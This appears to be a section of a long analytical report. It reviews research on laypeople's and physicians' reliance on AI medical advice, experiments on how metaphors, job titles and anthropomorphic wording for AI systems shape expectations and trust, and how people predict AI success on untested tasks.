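The models' own score for choosing an action received less attention than their 94.9% for naming the illness. Even when given a doctor's full description of the case, they chose the right action only slightly more than half the time. For someone at home with a bad headache, deciding whether to call an ambulance matters more than naming the illness.

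### Where the answers went wrong

Part of the loss occurred before the models gave any advice. One participant with a gallstones scenario reported severe stomach pains after a takeaway meal, lasting up to an hour, but didn't say where the pain was or how often it came. Command R+ suggested indigestion, and the participant agreed. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that user error of this kind seemed to explain about half of the mistakes. This is probably a rough estimate, because the team inspected only 30 conversations by hand.

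Users' wording also affected the advice they received. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes two people given the scenario of the bleed around the brain. Both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote of having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly advised getting help at once. The other described a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o said it might be a migraine and advised rest in a dark room. It would be unfair to blame the second user, because GPT-4o could have asked whether the headache came on suddenly, which is an obvious question for a doctor to ask.

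More of the loss occurred after the models had given good advice. GPT-4o named at least one relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, yet participants' final answers included one in at most 34.5% of cases. Blackburn (2025) reports in *Bot-ched advice* that users had often dropped the right diagnosis by the end of the chat. Bean and colleagues found that the models tended to mix good suggestions with bad ones and that users struggled to tell them apart. Many of these users relied too little on correct output, although they had little help recognizing it.

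A short formula shows how the two kinds of loss combine:

- r = a × u + (1 − a) × v

Here *r* is the share of final answers that are right, and *a* is the share of conversations in which the model names a relevant condition. Users give a right answer in a share *u* of the conversations where the model names a relevant condition and a share *v* of those where it doesn't. For GPT-4o, *a* was 65.7% and *r* was at most 34.5%. Setting *v* to zero gives users the most credit for following good advice, and *u* is then at most about 53%.

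If a better model named a relevant condition in every conversation, a company could truthfully advertise it as 100% accurate. But if users treated its answers as before, they would be right about 53% of the time, only six points better than people with a search engine.

A true claim about a model can in this way mislead people about how it performs in use. "Identifies the condition in 94.9% of cases" describes a model given a doctor's summary. A patient takes this as a prediction of how well the model will do when she describes her own symptoms. A human doctor's credential covers both situations, because medical training includes questioning patients who don't know which details matter. Rebecca Payne, a general practitioner and the study's clinical lead, told Blackburn that nobody gets through medical school on knowledge alone, and compared the exams to a driving theory test.

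Questioning patients is a large part of a doctor's work. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66. An exam question provides that history, so the test-taker doesn't have to ask for it.

The Oxford comparison also has weaknesses. Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, told heise online that saying the models performed well "alone" is somewhat misleading, because people with expertise had probably written the queries. Participants also acted out scripted illnesses, as The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* notes. People who are really ill might describe their symptoms better, because they can feel where it hurts, or worse, because they are frightened and in pain.

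Replacing the patients with another AI system doesn't solve this problem. When the Oxford team tried it, the simulated patients, using the same models, identified relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants did.

### Newer models

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ were among the best models available in late 2024, when the experiment took place. Current models are much stronger and may also be better at asking questions. AMIE's high ratings for eliciting complaints suggest that a system designed for medical interviews can do this well, at least in simulated exams. The Oxford percentages therefore shouldn't be quoted as a 2026 chatbot's performance.

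Several teams have tested newer systems, though mostly without human users. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) examines an earlier finding that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies in vignettes written by clinicians. It tests five leading models on 17 scenarios, both in the original study's constrained format and as messages a patient might write. It concludes that the test format changes how the models behave, so a score from one format is a poor guide to performance in another. It also rejects the conclusion that letting models talk naturally fixes their mistakes.

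A benchmark from November 2026, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, put patients' questions about breathing problems to GPT-5.5 and two other models. GPT-5.5 did best. The models answered many questions accurately and safely, but all three underestimated some emergencies and made some major safety errors.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* directly examines the step where the Oxford users had trouble. It tests whether models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude ask key questions first and correct a patient's unsafe plan. But none of these three tests shows whether ordinary people would now understand and follow the answers. A registered trial listed on Syfrah is designed to measure that for DeepSeek, a Chinese model, by comparing laypeople who use it with others who use a search engine.

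### Doctors who received wrong advice

Doctors should be better than the public at spotting a bad suggestion. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI and critically evaluating its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional sources.

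The researchers randomly divided the physicians into two groups of 22. One group received GPT-4o's unmodified, error-free recommendations. The other group received recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know the group assignments graded the answers.

| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
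|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−8.3 to −19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the reasoning score on the other three fell by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians never saw the bad advice.

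The trial was small, the cases were fictitious, and an advisor that is wrong on half of its cases is much worse than a current model. There was also no group without AI, so the scores don't measure over-reliance directly. A physician who would have missed a diagnosis unaided gets it right with good advice and wrong with bad advice, and comparing the groups counts this as harm from the bad advice. Part of the 14-point difference may therefore be help that one group didn't get.

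An experiment on mammograms avoids part of this problem because it compared readers' performance with and without wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

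Advice can mislead doctors in some cases and still help them overall. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found both effects when 46 physicians made 736 paired decisions about skin conditions without being told that some of the model's answers were wrong. The model was right on 86.4% of the questions eligible for the study, so most of its advice was good. Among 68 medical students in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 77.5% of first-choice diagnoses were correct with a language model, compared with 32.4% without one. In one case, 85.3% of the students with a model got the answer, while none of those without one did.

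It is less clear how often doctors copy AI advice at work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how the doctors would have responded to a wrong suggestion.

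This evidence also doesn't show that a "doctor-level" label makes people follow bad advice. Qazi and colleagues varied the quality of the recommendations, and both groups knew the recommendations came from ChatGPT. The radiologists in the other experiment all heard the same story about a new AI product, and ten correct suggestions in a row had given them a reason to trust it. Neither experiment varied only the description of the AI, which experiments on health chatbot personas do. Fluent, confident wording might also add to automation bias, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no direct test of that.

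### Doctors who ignored right advice

The opposite mistake, relying too little on AI, showed up in a trial at several US institutions. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to a language model would improve physicians' diagnoses. As *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts, 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. The median score was 76% for those with the model and 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it.

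The physicians with access therefore gained almost nothing from a source that was better than they were. Some may have rejected correct answers, while others may never have seen them because they asked poor questions, as happened to the public in the Oxford study. The median scores are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

In Qazi and colleagues' trial, about 9.5% of first-choice diagnoses were still wrong in the group that had error-free advice available for every case. Those mistakes include cases in which the physician never looked at the advice.

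*Study suggests physician's medical decisions benefit from chatbot* (Armitage, 2025) describes a later Stanford study of decisions about treatment and care. Doctors with a chatbot did as well as the chatbot alone, but no better, and they did better than doctors who had only the internet and medical references. This is a counterexample to the JAMA essay's rule that adding a doctor makes a superior AI system worse.

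Whether a doctor's check improves on the AI depends on both kinds of mistake and on how accurate the AI is to begin with. Suppose that whenever a doctor rejects a wrong answer, she replaces it with the right one, and whenever she rejects a right answer, she replaces it with a wrong one. If *p* is the AI's accuracy:

- accuracy after checking = p × (1 − under-reliance) + (1 − p) × (1 − over-reliance)

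If a doctor rejects 5% of an AI's right answers and accepts 75% of its wrong ones, her checking raises accuracy from 80% to 81% with an AI that is right 80% of the time, but lowers it from 90% to 88% with one that is right 90% of the time. Her checking starts to lower accuracy when the AI is right more than about 83% of the time. The core of Emanuel's argument is that as AI systems improve, doctors whose habits stay the same will eventually introduce more errors than they correct.

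The measure counts every error equally, but some medical errors do more harm than others. With the 90% system, in every 100 cases the doctor changes four or five right answers to wrong ones and corrects two or three wrong ones. If she catches missed strokes but mislabels rashes, patients are better off with her checking. She could also do much better by concentrating on the kinds of case where the system tends to fail, but she can't learn which those are from a claim that it "outperforms doctors".

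## Experiments that change only how an AI system is described

To isolate a label's effect, an experimenter has to present the same system under different, randomly assigned descriptions. Researchers have done this with metaphors, job titles, personas and anthropomorphic wording. Their results seem to contradict each other, partly because some participants used the system and others only read about it.

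### A travel agent introduced as a toddler

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, asked online workers to plan a holiday with the help of a chatbot. Participants compared trips from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris, then chose a hotel and two flights. The chatbot was actually five trained customer-support workers, who typed replies using a database of flights and hotels and told participants when a question went beyond it. The support workers didn't know which description of the chatbot each participant had read.

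The descriptions varied in warmth and competence, which many social psychologists regard as the two main dimensions on which people judge one another. After a pretest with 50 ratings per metaphor, the team chose four: a "trained professional travel assistant" (high on both), a "shrewd travel executive" (competent but cold), a "toddler" (warm but not competent) and an "inexperienced teenager" (low on both). Four groups of participants each read that the bot was "modeled after" one of these, and a fifth group read no metaphor.

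Two psychological theories predict opposite effects of introducing a bot as a professional. According to assimilation theory, people adjust what they perceive to fit their expectations, so the bot should seem more professional. According to contrast theory, people judge an experience by how far it exceeds or falls short of their expectations, so the bot should be harder to like.

The first experiment had 140 participants after the team dropped 13 who suspected that a human was typing. The remaining participants rated the bot on five-point scales. The effect size η² is roughly the share of the variation in ratings explained by how competent the metaphor made the bot sound.

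| Rating out of 5 | Low-competence metaphors | High-competence metaphors | η² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before use | 2.41 | 3.10 | 0.12 |
| Usability, after use | 4.02 | 3.58 | 0.06 |
| Intention to go on using it | 4.25 | 3.42 | 0.12 |
| Desire to cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 | 0.19 |

People expected less of the bot when it was described as a toddler or a teenager, but the order reversed once they had used it. Their intention to keep using it differed by 0.83 points, about 0.7 of a standard deviation, which is a substantial effect for a single phrase. The results on competence therefore favour contrast theory.

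The effects of warmth were closer to what assimilation theory predicts. People were more eager to cooperate with a bot that had a warm description (4.23 versus 3.85). They also wrote more to it (101 words versus 82) and talked with it for about four minutes longer. Warmth had no significant effect on whether they intended to keep using it.

Khadpe and colleagues conclude that people are less forgiving when a supposedly competent system makes mistakes, but the ratings they collected support this only weakly. People who had read a high-competence metaphor expected to rate the bot's usability at 3.10 and rated it at 3.58 after the conversation, so on average it hadn't disappointed them. The bot exceeded the low-competence group's expectations by more, at 1.61 points.

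The group without a metaphor expected 2.99, nearly as much as the high-competence group. The flattering descriptions therefore raised expectations only slightly, and most of the initial difference came from the unflattering ones lowering them. A company may gain less than it hopes from advertising its AI as an expert to people who already expect one.

"Trained professional" was also close to the truth, since trained customer-support workers wrote every reply. The false description, "toddler", produced happier users, so how much people like a system after using it is a poor test of whether its label is accurate. The high-competence metaphors were better for well-placed trust, because they left people's expectations much closer to the ratings they later gave.

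### From toddler to graduate

The second experiment by Khadpe and colleagues is more useful for judging real labels because it added "middle schooler", "young student" and "recent graduate" to the toddler and the trained professional. Companies don't market AI travel agents as toddler-level, and OpenAI had long since replaced GPT-3 when Mira Murati compared it to a toddler. The experiment had 120 participants, 20 in each of six groups. All five metaphors were fairly warm, so they differed mainly in competence.

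Participants' intention to keep using the bot fell as the metaphor became more competent, from 4.42 for the toddler to 3.55 for the young student, 3.45 for the recent graduate and 3.35 for the trained professional. But the toddler accounted for nearly all of the effect, and the others did not differ significantly from one another. The change from recent graduate to trained professional, perhaps the nearest equivalent to going from "intern" to "PhD-level", lowered intention by 0.1 points. With 20 people per group, the experiment couldn't have detected a difference that small, and it could easily have missed a larger one.

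Desire to cooperate followed a different order. The toddler label again came first, at 4.50, but the middle schooler label came last, at 3.52, behind the professional label at 3.87. The data are therefore better evidence that an absurdly low label leads to a pleasant surprise than that each lower label improves ratings.

In a third experiment, another 80 people read one of the four original metaphors and, without having used the system, rated how likely they were to try it and to use it long term. The professional scored 3.35, the executive 2.55, the toddler 1.63 and the teenager 1.38. The metaphor's competence had an η² of 0.34, far larger than any effect in the first experiment. People also said they would be more willing to cooperate with the professional and tolerate its errors (3.40, against 1.65 for the toddler). In the first experiment, by contrast, people who had used the bot were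 more willing to cooperate with the versions whose metaphors suggested low competence.

A company thus has a reason to choose an impressive label even if some users later leave. Suppose 1,000 people see each description. If 40% try the AI described as a professional and 60% of those stay, the company keeps 240 users. If 10% try the one described as a toddler and 85% of those stay, it keeps 85. These percentages are invented, because a rating on a five-point scale isn't a probability, but they show how a label can lower satisfaction and still leave the company with more users.

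Khadpe and colleagues suggest attracting people with a competent description, then lowering their expectations as soon as the conversation starts, for example by having the bot introduce itself as a trainee. They also had 50 people rate the published descriptions of five real social chatbots, and the competence ratings fell between "recent graduate" and "trained professional." One of these chatbots, Xiaoice, had millions of monthly users, while Microsoft had withdrawn another, Tay. Described competence alone can't explain that difference, and Tay's description was also unusually cold.

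These experiments date from 2020, when a bot that conversed as well as a person would have surprised almost anyone, whereas competent help with a hotel booking would hardly surprise a user in 2026. Since contrast depends on the gap between expectation and experience, the same metaphors could have quite different effects today. Sessions lasted about 15 to 20 minutes and the operators performed at a human level throughout, so the results also don't show how people treat a "professional" that keeps failing. The team didn't measure trust or whether anyone accepted a wrong answer.

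### Managers, teachers and credit analysts

Job titles are closer to the labels that companies use. *Let me transfer you to our AI-based manager* (Jeon, 2022) reports three experiments on AI customer service agents, using written scenarios and in some cases a working chatbot. Customers found an AI "manager" more likeable, knowledgeable and trustworthy than an AI "representative", and also rated it above a human manager. The manager title improved satisfaction, attitudes to the brand and intentions to buy what the agent recommended.

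Intending to follow a recommendation is close to relying on it, but these results provide little evidence about whether the trust was well placed. A product recommendation has no correct answer to check it against, so a customer who buys the manager's choice hasn't clearly made a mistake.

Customers also thought better of the AI manager when an AI representative had transferred them to it than when a human had. Being transferred to a manager usually means that somebody is taking the problem seriously, so part of the benefit may come from the apparent escalation.

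Most companies choose humbler titles, such as "assistant". *When does the "assistant" heuristic work?* (Yanit, 2025) tested whether such titles make people more willing to use an AI service. In a pretest, 313 people rated tasks by how critical they were, meaning how personal and private they were and how much could go wrong. Three experiments, with 300 to 308 people each, then compared a lower and a higher title for the same product.

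| Task, with its criticality out of 7 | Willingness to use, lower title | Willingness to use, higher title |
|---|---|---|
| Managing work tasks (4.54) | Task assistant: 5.14 | Task manager: 5.46 |
| Tutoring (4.98) | Teaching assistant: 5.22 | Teacher: 5.54 |
| Improving a credit score (5.44) | Credit assistant: 5.02 | Credit analyst: 4.63 |

The higher title raised willingness for the first two tasks and lowered it for the third. All three effects are small. For each of the first two, Cohen's d, the difference between the group averages measured in standard deviations, is 0.25. This means a randomly chosen reader of the higher title would be more willing than a randomly chosen reader of the other title about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if titles made no difference.

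Yanit explains the first two results by saying that a higher title makes the AI seem more humanlike and therefore more competent, so people want to use it. When the stakes are high, Yanit argues, a high-ranking machine threatens people's own status, so they deny it human qualities and look for an ally, which an "assistant" sounds like.

The questionnaire answers fit this account, but participants gave all of them in one sitting, so the order of the steps is uncertain. Perceived risk could also be a simpler explanation, because participants considered the credit analyst riskier than the credit assistant, regardless of how human either one seemed.

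The experiments changed the titles along with the stakes, so the reversal may come from the word "analyst" rather than the stakes. A "credit analyst" could be the person at the bank who turns you down, while a "teacher" is usually on the student's side. Separating the two explanations would require testing the same pair of titles on a trivial and a serious version of one task. The statistical evidence isn't strong either, because the three p-values (the probability of a difference at least this large if titles had no effect) are between 0.03 and 0.04, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05.

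Participants in these three experiments read a few sentences about an AI system, with a screenshot in two of the experiments, but never used one. The results should therefore be grouped with those of the third travel experiment, where people also judged only a description. Both here and in that travel experiment, a higher rank usually made a system more attractive.

The titles of AI products on the market are a poor guide to which product is better. Yanit points out that two therapy chatbots with nearly identical functions are presented as a "coach" (Wysa) and a "psychologist" (JoBot). One medical product is called an "assistant" and another an "AI Doctor". Yanit suggests that a cheap change of title may do more to make a product seem competent than expensive technical work, but acknowledges the ethical problem, since AI systems still give wrong information and some people will rely on it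 in serious matters.

*The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) summarizes a 2023 study by Biro, Linder and Neyens, in which people who used a health chatbot with a "Nursing Student" persona rated it less usable than people who used a "Nurse" or "Doctor" version. This is the opposite of the toddler result, so a lower title doesn't always benefit from contrast after use. Perhaps a student is believable enough for users to read inexperience into the answers, while nobody seriously expects a travel bot to behave like a toddler. The subject may also matter, since people are less willing to accept a beginner in medicine than in holiday planning.

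Some experiments compare an AI adviser with a human one, which makes the effects of labels harder to interpret. Hou and Jung (2021) studied expert labels for both kinds of adviser. If people prefer advice from "an experienced doctor" to advice from "an algorithm", they may value the human or the experience. A fair test needs a person and a program, each described both with and without an expert label. Otherwise, researchers can mistake an effect of the label for a general liking or distrust of machines.

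### A scientific or a friendly manner

Degachi and colleagues at Delft University of Technology studied what people did with a wrong answer, which the experiments on metaphors and titles had not done. They showed 57 people a prepared conversation with a health search assistant about coffee and the heart. One version had a scientific style, with statistics and technical terms, and called filtered coffee "less atherogenic" than boiled coffee. The other had a friendly style, with humour and emojis, and said filtered coffee was less likely to "mess up your cholesterol levels".

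Each assistant's style implied a title, although neither had one. In a separate check, people matched the scientific version with the role of health expert 28 times out of 42, and the friendly version 11 times out of 44. They more often matched the friendly version with the role of online health influencer.

The researchers put a factual error into one of the three answers in each conversation. Every answer linked to two pages with the correct information. Participants then answered one true-or-false question per answer and received a small payment for each one they got right. The researchers expected people to agree more often with the scientific assistant and to make more mistakes as a result.

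The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they agreed with the assistant, how many questions they got right or how much they trusted it. Both groups rated its competence, its benevolence and their trust in it above the middle of the scale.

This is weak evidence that an expert manner has no effect on over-reliance. Each participant saw only one wrong answer, so each group had about 28 chances to accept one. If half of each group did, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 26 percentage points. The experiment would probably have missed an effect large enough to matter a great deal, such as an extra 15% of users accepting a false health claim.

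Agreement was also an imperfect sign of reliance. Some participants read a correct answer and drew the wrong conclusion from it. One read a false limit of 600 mg, presumably of caffeine, and still got the question right by reasoning that 500 mg was close enough to be harmful, so the scoring would count that person as having resisted the error.

The team did find that people opened the source pages more often in the friendly condition. I wouldn't put much weight on this result, because two thirds of the participants clicked no links, four opened source pages more than 20 times each, and the statistical model fitted 18 coefficients to data from 57 people. In the model, the effect of style also appeared to depend on health literacy, the ability to find and use health information. People with low health literacy clicked more links in the scientific version, perhaps because they found it hard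 to follow.

Some participants said the links made them trust the assistant more, even though they hadn't opened any. People can apparently take a link, like a credential, as a sign of quality without checking it.

### Does it matter if an AI "thinks"?

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether anthropomorphic wording makes people overestimate AI systems, as its critics often assume. The 815 participants, all in the United States, answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. The articles covered either large language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films and products. For each subject, one version used anthropomorphic wording and the other used as little as possible. For example, where the first said that nobody fully understands how the models "think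 and make the decisions they do", the second referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

The questions covered responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society. The team analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses. A factor of 10 in favour of an effect means the data are ten times as likely if the effect exists as if it doesn't. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this method can provide evidence that there is no effect.

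When the team combined the two subjects, the evidence favoured no difference between the wordings on 12 of the 13 outcomes. The thirteenth, whether AI would match human teachers, was inconclusive.

Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society much more negatively (Bayes factor about 147,000) and had less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor about 37). A single reading session can evidently change people's opinions, so the null result for wording doesn't simply mean that the participants were impossible to influence.

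The result on safety testing is less reliable than the result on the effect on society, which was measured with the same question before and after reading. For safety testing, everyone answered one set of questions before reading and a different set afterward, so some of the change may come from the difference in questions. The comparison of wordings avoids this problem because all the groups saw the same questions.

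This doesn't show that credential comparisons are harmless. Calling a system "PhD-level" makes a claim about what it can do, whereas changing "decides" to "computes" mostly leaves such claims unchanged. The articles about danger also made claims, and they changed people's minds. So I expect a credential to have more effect than a verb, but Hou and colleagues didn't test one. They also asked about AI in general, and someone can trust a particular chatbot more without changing their opinion of AI's place in society. They note that small effects could build up over years of exposure.

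In an earlier experiment, reported in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) asked people directly about their trust in products. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two legal advice systems or two online health services, and wrote a short anthropomorphic pitch and a plainer one for each product. The 954 participants always saw the anthropomorphic pitch for one product next to the plainer pitch for its rival, and chose the product they would trust more. When they thought of themselves as the user, they chose the anthropomorphic pitch 2,544 times and the plainer one 2,441 times, a 51% to 49% split that could easily be due to chance.

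The exceptions included recommendation systems and personal assistants, for which people preferred the anthropomorphic pitches. Of the two legal products, people preferred the anthropomorphic pitch for JurisDecide and the plain one for Judy. A few such exceptions will occur by chance among many products, but people preferred the anthropomorphic pitch for personal assistants in both rounds of the study, even though the team changed the type of wording between rounds.

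Participants' comments suggest they were thinking about other things. Many chose the product that would do less damage if it failed, and one trusted AI more with moving goods than with moving people. Others misinterpreted the plain wording. One chose a product because it "doesn't use neural networks" and so was probably more accurate, but the pitch had only omitted the term. Careful wording can evidently also mislead people if it hides what kind of technology they are buying.

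Participants had to choose one of the two products, so someone who distrusted both still counted as trusting one. The percentages show which description people preferred, but not whether anyone trusted a product enough to use it.

Hou and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which Dorsch and Deroy labelled AI in cars "trustworthy" or "reliable". According to Hou and colleagues, neither this study nor the one by Inie and colleagues found an overall effect on judgments of AI products, although effects may depend on the technology, the wording and what researchers measure.

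### When a description changes the conversation

A statement about a system's motives can have a clearer effect. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* describes a 2023 experiment in which 310 people talked to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour. Beforehand, the researchers told one group that the chatbot cared about their wellbeing, another that it had no motives, and a third that it would try to deceive them. Half of each group talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3 and the other half to a version of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s.

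In the first group, 88% came to believe that the chatbot was caring, as did 79% of the second group that it was neutral, but only 44% of the third group that it was manipulative. People who had heard the chatbot described as caring also rated its mental health advice higher. Judgments moved towards the description, as judgments of warmth did in the travel experiment.

People who thought the chatbot was caring also wrote to it more positively, and its replies became more positive in turn. When people thought it was manipulative, the opposite happened, and the difference grew as they talked. The effects were stronger with GPT-3 than with ELIZA. Khadpe and colleagues had found no significant differences in the kinds of words people used, but their participants were booking flights and had little reason to say anything personal.

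The groups started with identical software but received different answers because they wrote different things to it, so the description was not the only thing that differed. A credential label could have the same effect. Someone who believes she is talking to an expert might ask a more detailed question and get a better answer, or she might leave out background that she expects an expert to know. Researchers can isolate the label's effect on judgment by showing everyone the same fixed answers, as the Delft team did, but to learn what a label does in everyday use, they have to let the conversations diverge.

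The article warns that flattering descriptions might lead people to trust a system too much and follow incorrect advice. This extrapolation is plausible, but the researchers measured only beliefs, ratings and tone.

### Which outcomes the descriptions changed

Sorting the results by outcome resolves some of the apparent conflict between them.

| Outcome | Descriptions that had an effect | Descriptions with little or no detectable effect |
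|---|---|---|
| Expected or perceived ability | Competence metaphors (Khadpe and colleagues), job titles (Jeon), statements about motives (MIT News) | Anthropomorphic wording, on whether AI will match human doctors (Hou and colleagues) |
| Willingness to use | Competence metaphors: higher before use, lower after it (Khadpe and colleagues). Higher titles: up for two tasks, down for credit advice (Yanit) | None |
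| Stated trust | "Manager" instead of "representative" (Jeon) | Anthropomorphic wording overall (Inie and colleagues), scientific or friendly style (Degachi and colleagues) |
| Acceptance of wrong answers | None | Scientific or friendly style, with wide uncertainty (Degachi and colleagues) |

There is good evidence that descriptions can change what people expect from an AI system and whether they want to use it. The evidence on trust is mixed, and there is almost no evidence on how descriptions affect people's responses to wrong answers. The strength of the evidence that labels affect how people respond to AI therefore depends on which response the researchers measured.

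None of these experiments measured a calibration gap. Degachi and colleagues came closest, since they knew which answers were wrong and recorded whether people agreed with those answers. In the experiments by Yanit and by Inie and colleagues, people read about the products but never used them, so they had no right or wrong answers to judge. Khadpe and colleagues kept performance constant but asked about usability, and people can find a system easy to use even when it is wrong.

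None of these experiments presented a system as "PhD-level", an "intern" or an "AI employee" and then counted how many of its errors people caught. Researchers could easily design such a test by giving everyone the same set of right and wrong answers and changing only the label, with one group seeing no label. They would ask people beforehand how many answers they expected to be right, overall and for each type of task. Because people also form beliefs by watching a system succeed or fail, the researchers would have to wait until the end to reveal the correct answers.

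The test would need many more decisions than the Delft experiment had. A common rule of thumb, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is:

- wrong answers judged per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here *p* is the typical rate of over-reliance and *d* is the difference the researchers want to detect. If people accept about half of the wrong answers and the label changes that rate by ten percentage points, each group has to judge about 400 wrong answers. Forty people in each group could judge ten each. But one person's decisions tend to resemble each other, so the researchers would need more than forty.

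They would also have to count the right answers that people rejected. Suppose a system gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Under the label "expert", users accept 76 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones. Under "intern", they accept 64 and 10. Switching from "expert" to "intern" cuts over-reliance from 75% to 50%, but it raises under-reliance from 5% to 20% and reduces the number of correct decisions from 81 to 74. Users catch five more errors but reject 12 more right answers, so the change is worthwhile only if accepting an error does more than 2.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right answer.

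## How people predict an AI system's success on tasks they have not seen

Nobody can test an AI system on every task before using it, so people have to guess how well it will do on the others. For example, a law office that hears that a model passed the bar exam has to guess how it will handle leases and witness statements. Statisticians have a formula for making this kind of guess about a person, and economists and psychologists have recently measured how people make it about AI systems.

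### From a test score to an untested task

Suppose a group of people take a test and then attempt some other task, and that the scores on both follow a bell curve. Convert each score to standard units, which count how many standard deviations it lies above or below the group's average. The best prediction for one person is then:

- expected standing on the new task = correlation between the two tasks × standing on the test

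A correlation of 0 means the test score doesn't help predict performance on the task, and a correlation of 1 means the test and the task rank everyone identically. A score at the 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations above average. If the correlation is 0.6, the expected standing on the new task is 0.6 × 1.28 = 0.77 standard deviations above average, or about the 78th percentile. If the correlation is 0.1, the expected standing is 0.13, or about the 55th percentile, which is barely better than a random pick.

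Individual scores vary around this prediction. With a correlation of 0.6, about 83% of people who scored at the 90th percentile will score above average on the new task, compared with about 55% when the correlation is 0.1.

Employers get a rough sense of the correlation from experience with people, though they don't do this calculation. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that when people take a varied set of cognitive tests, a single factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in their scores. For ten equally correlated tests, this implies correlations between about 0.33 and 0.56, so 0.6 is slightly high even for people.

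### Why a correlation among people may not carry over

How well success on one task predicts success on another depends on who or what is doing the tasks. Adults who can add three numbers can nearly always count the zeros in a table, since both tasks need little more than a primary school education and some patience. *Artificial Effort* (2026) reports the results of 23 language models on small tasks of this kind, which economists use in experiments on effort. The models averaged 100% on addition and 27.2% on counting zeros, although economists have traditionally considered addition more demanding.

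The formula also relies on the norm group because it pulls every prediction towards the group's average on the new task. This is sensible for a person, because the average is the best guess about someone you know nothing else about. But an AI system's success on an unfamiliar task may be far above or below the human average, so even someone who knew the right correlation could make a bad prediction by treating the system as a member of the group.

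### Human projection

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) studies human projection, the assumption that whatever is hard for people is also hard for an AI system.

Their model starts from how people judge one another. Each person has some level of ability and each task some level of difficulty, and success becomes likelier with more ability or less difficulty. Solving a hard problem is strong evidence of high ability, because weak candidates rarely manage it. Failing an easy one is strong evidence of low ability. To apply this to an AI system, an observer has to judge how hard each task is for the system, and the model assumes that human difficulty creeps in:

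- perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI

Here λ runs from 0 to 1. At 0, the observer ignores human difficulty, and at 1, the observer relies on it completely.

To measure projection, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test and gave them to adults online. They defined a question's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5, in its August 2023 version, answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the adults. It failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty, and a question's difficulty for adults explained only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's success.

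Another 911 people then predicted how ChatGPT would do, while 222 predicted how a randomly chosen person would do. The average prediction for ChatGPT was 80%, which was almost exactly right. However, people expected it to score about 90% on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest, when it actually scored around 80% on both.

Participants also saw whether the agent had solved one other question, and then revised their prediction. For ChatGPT, the regression results imply that success on a very hard question raised expectations by about 13 percentage points more than success on a very easy one. Failure on a very easy question lowered expectations by about 5 points more than failure on a hard one.

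Dreyfuss and Raux leave open whether projection is a mistake. Someone who knows little about a system needs some basis for predicting its performance, and learning about each task separately takes a long time. The harm from projection depends on how much the tasks that are hard for the system differ from those that are hard for people.

### All of the work or none of it

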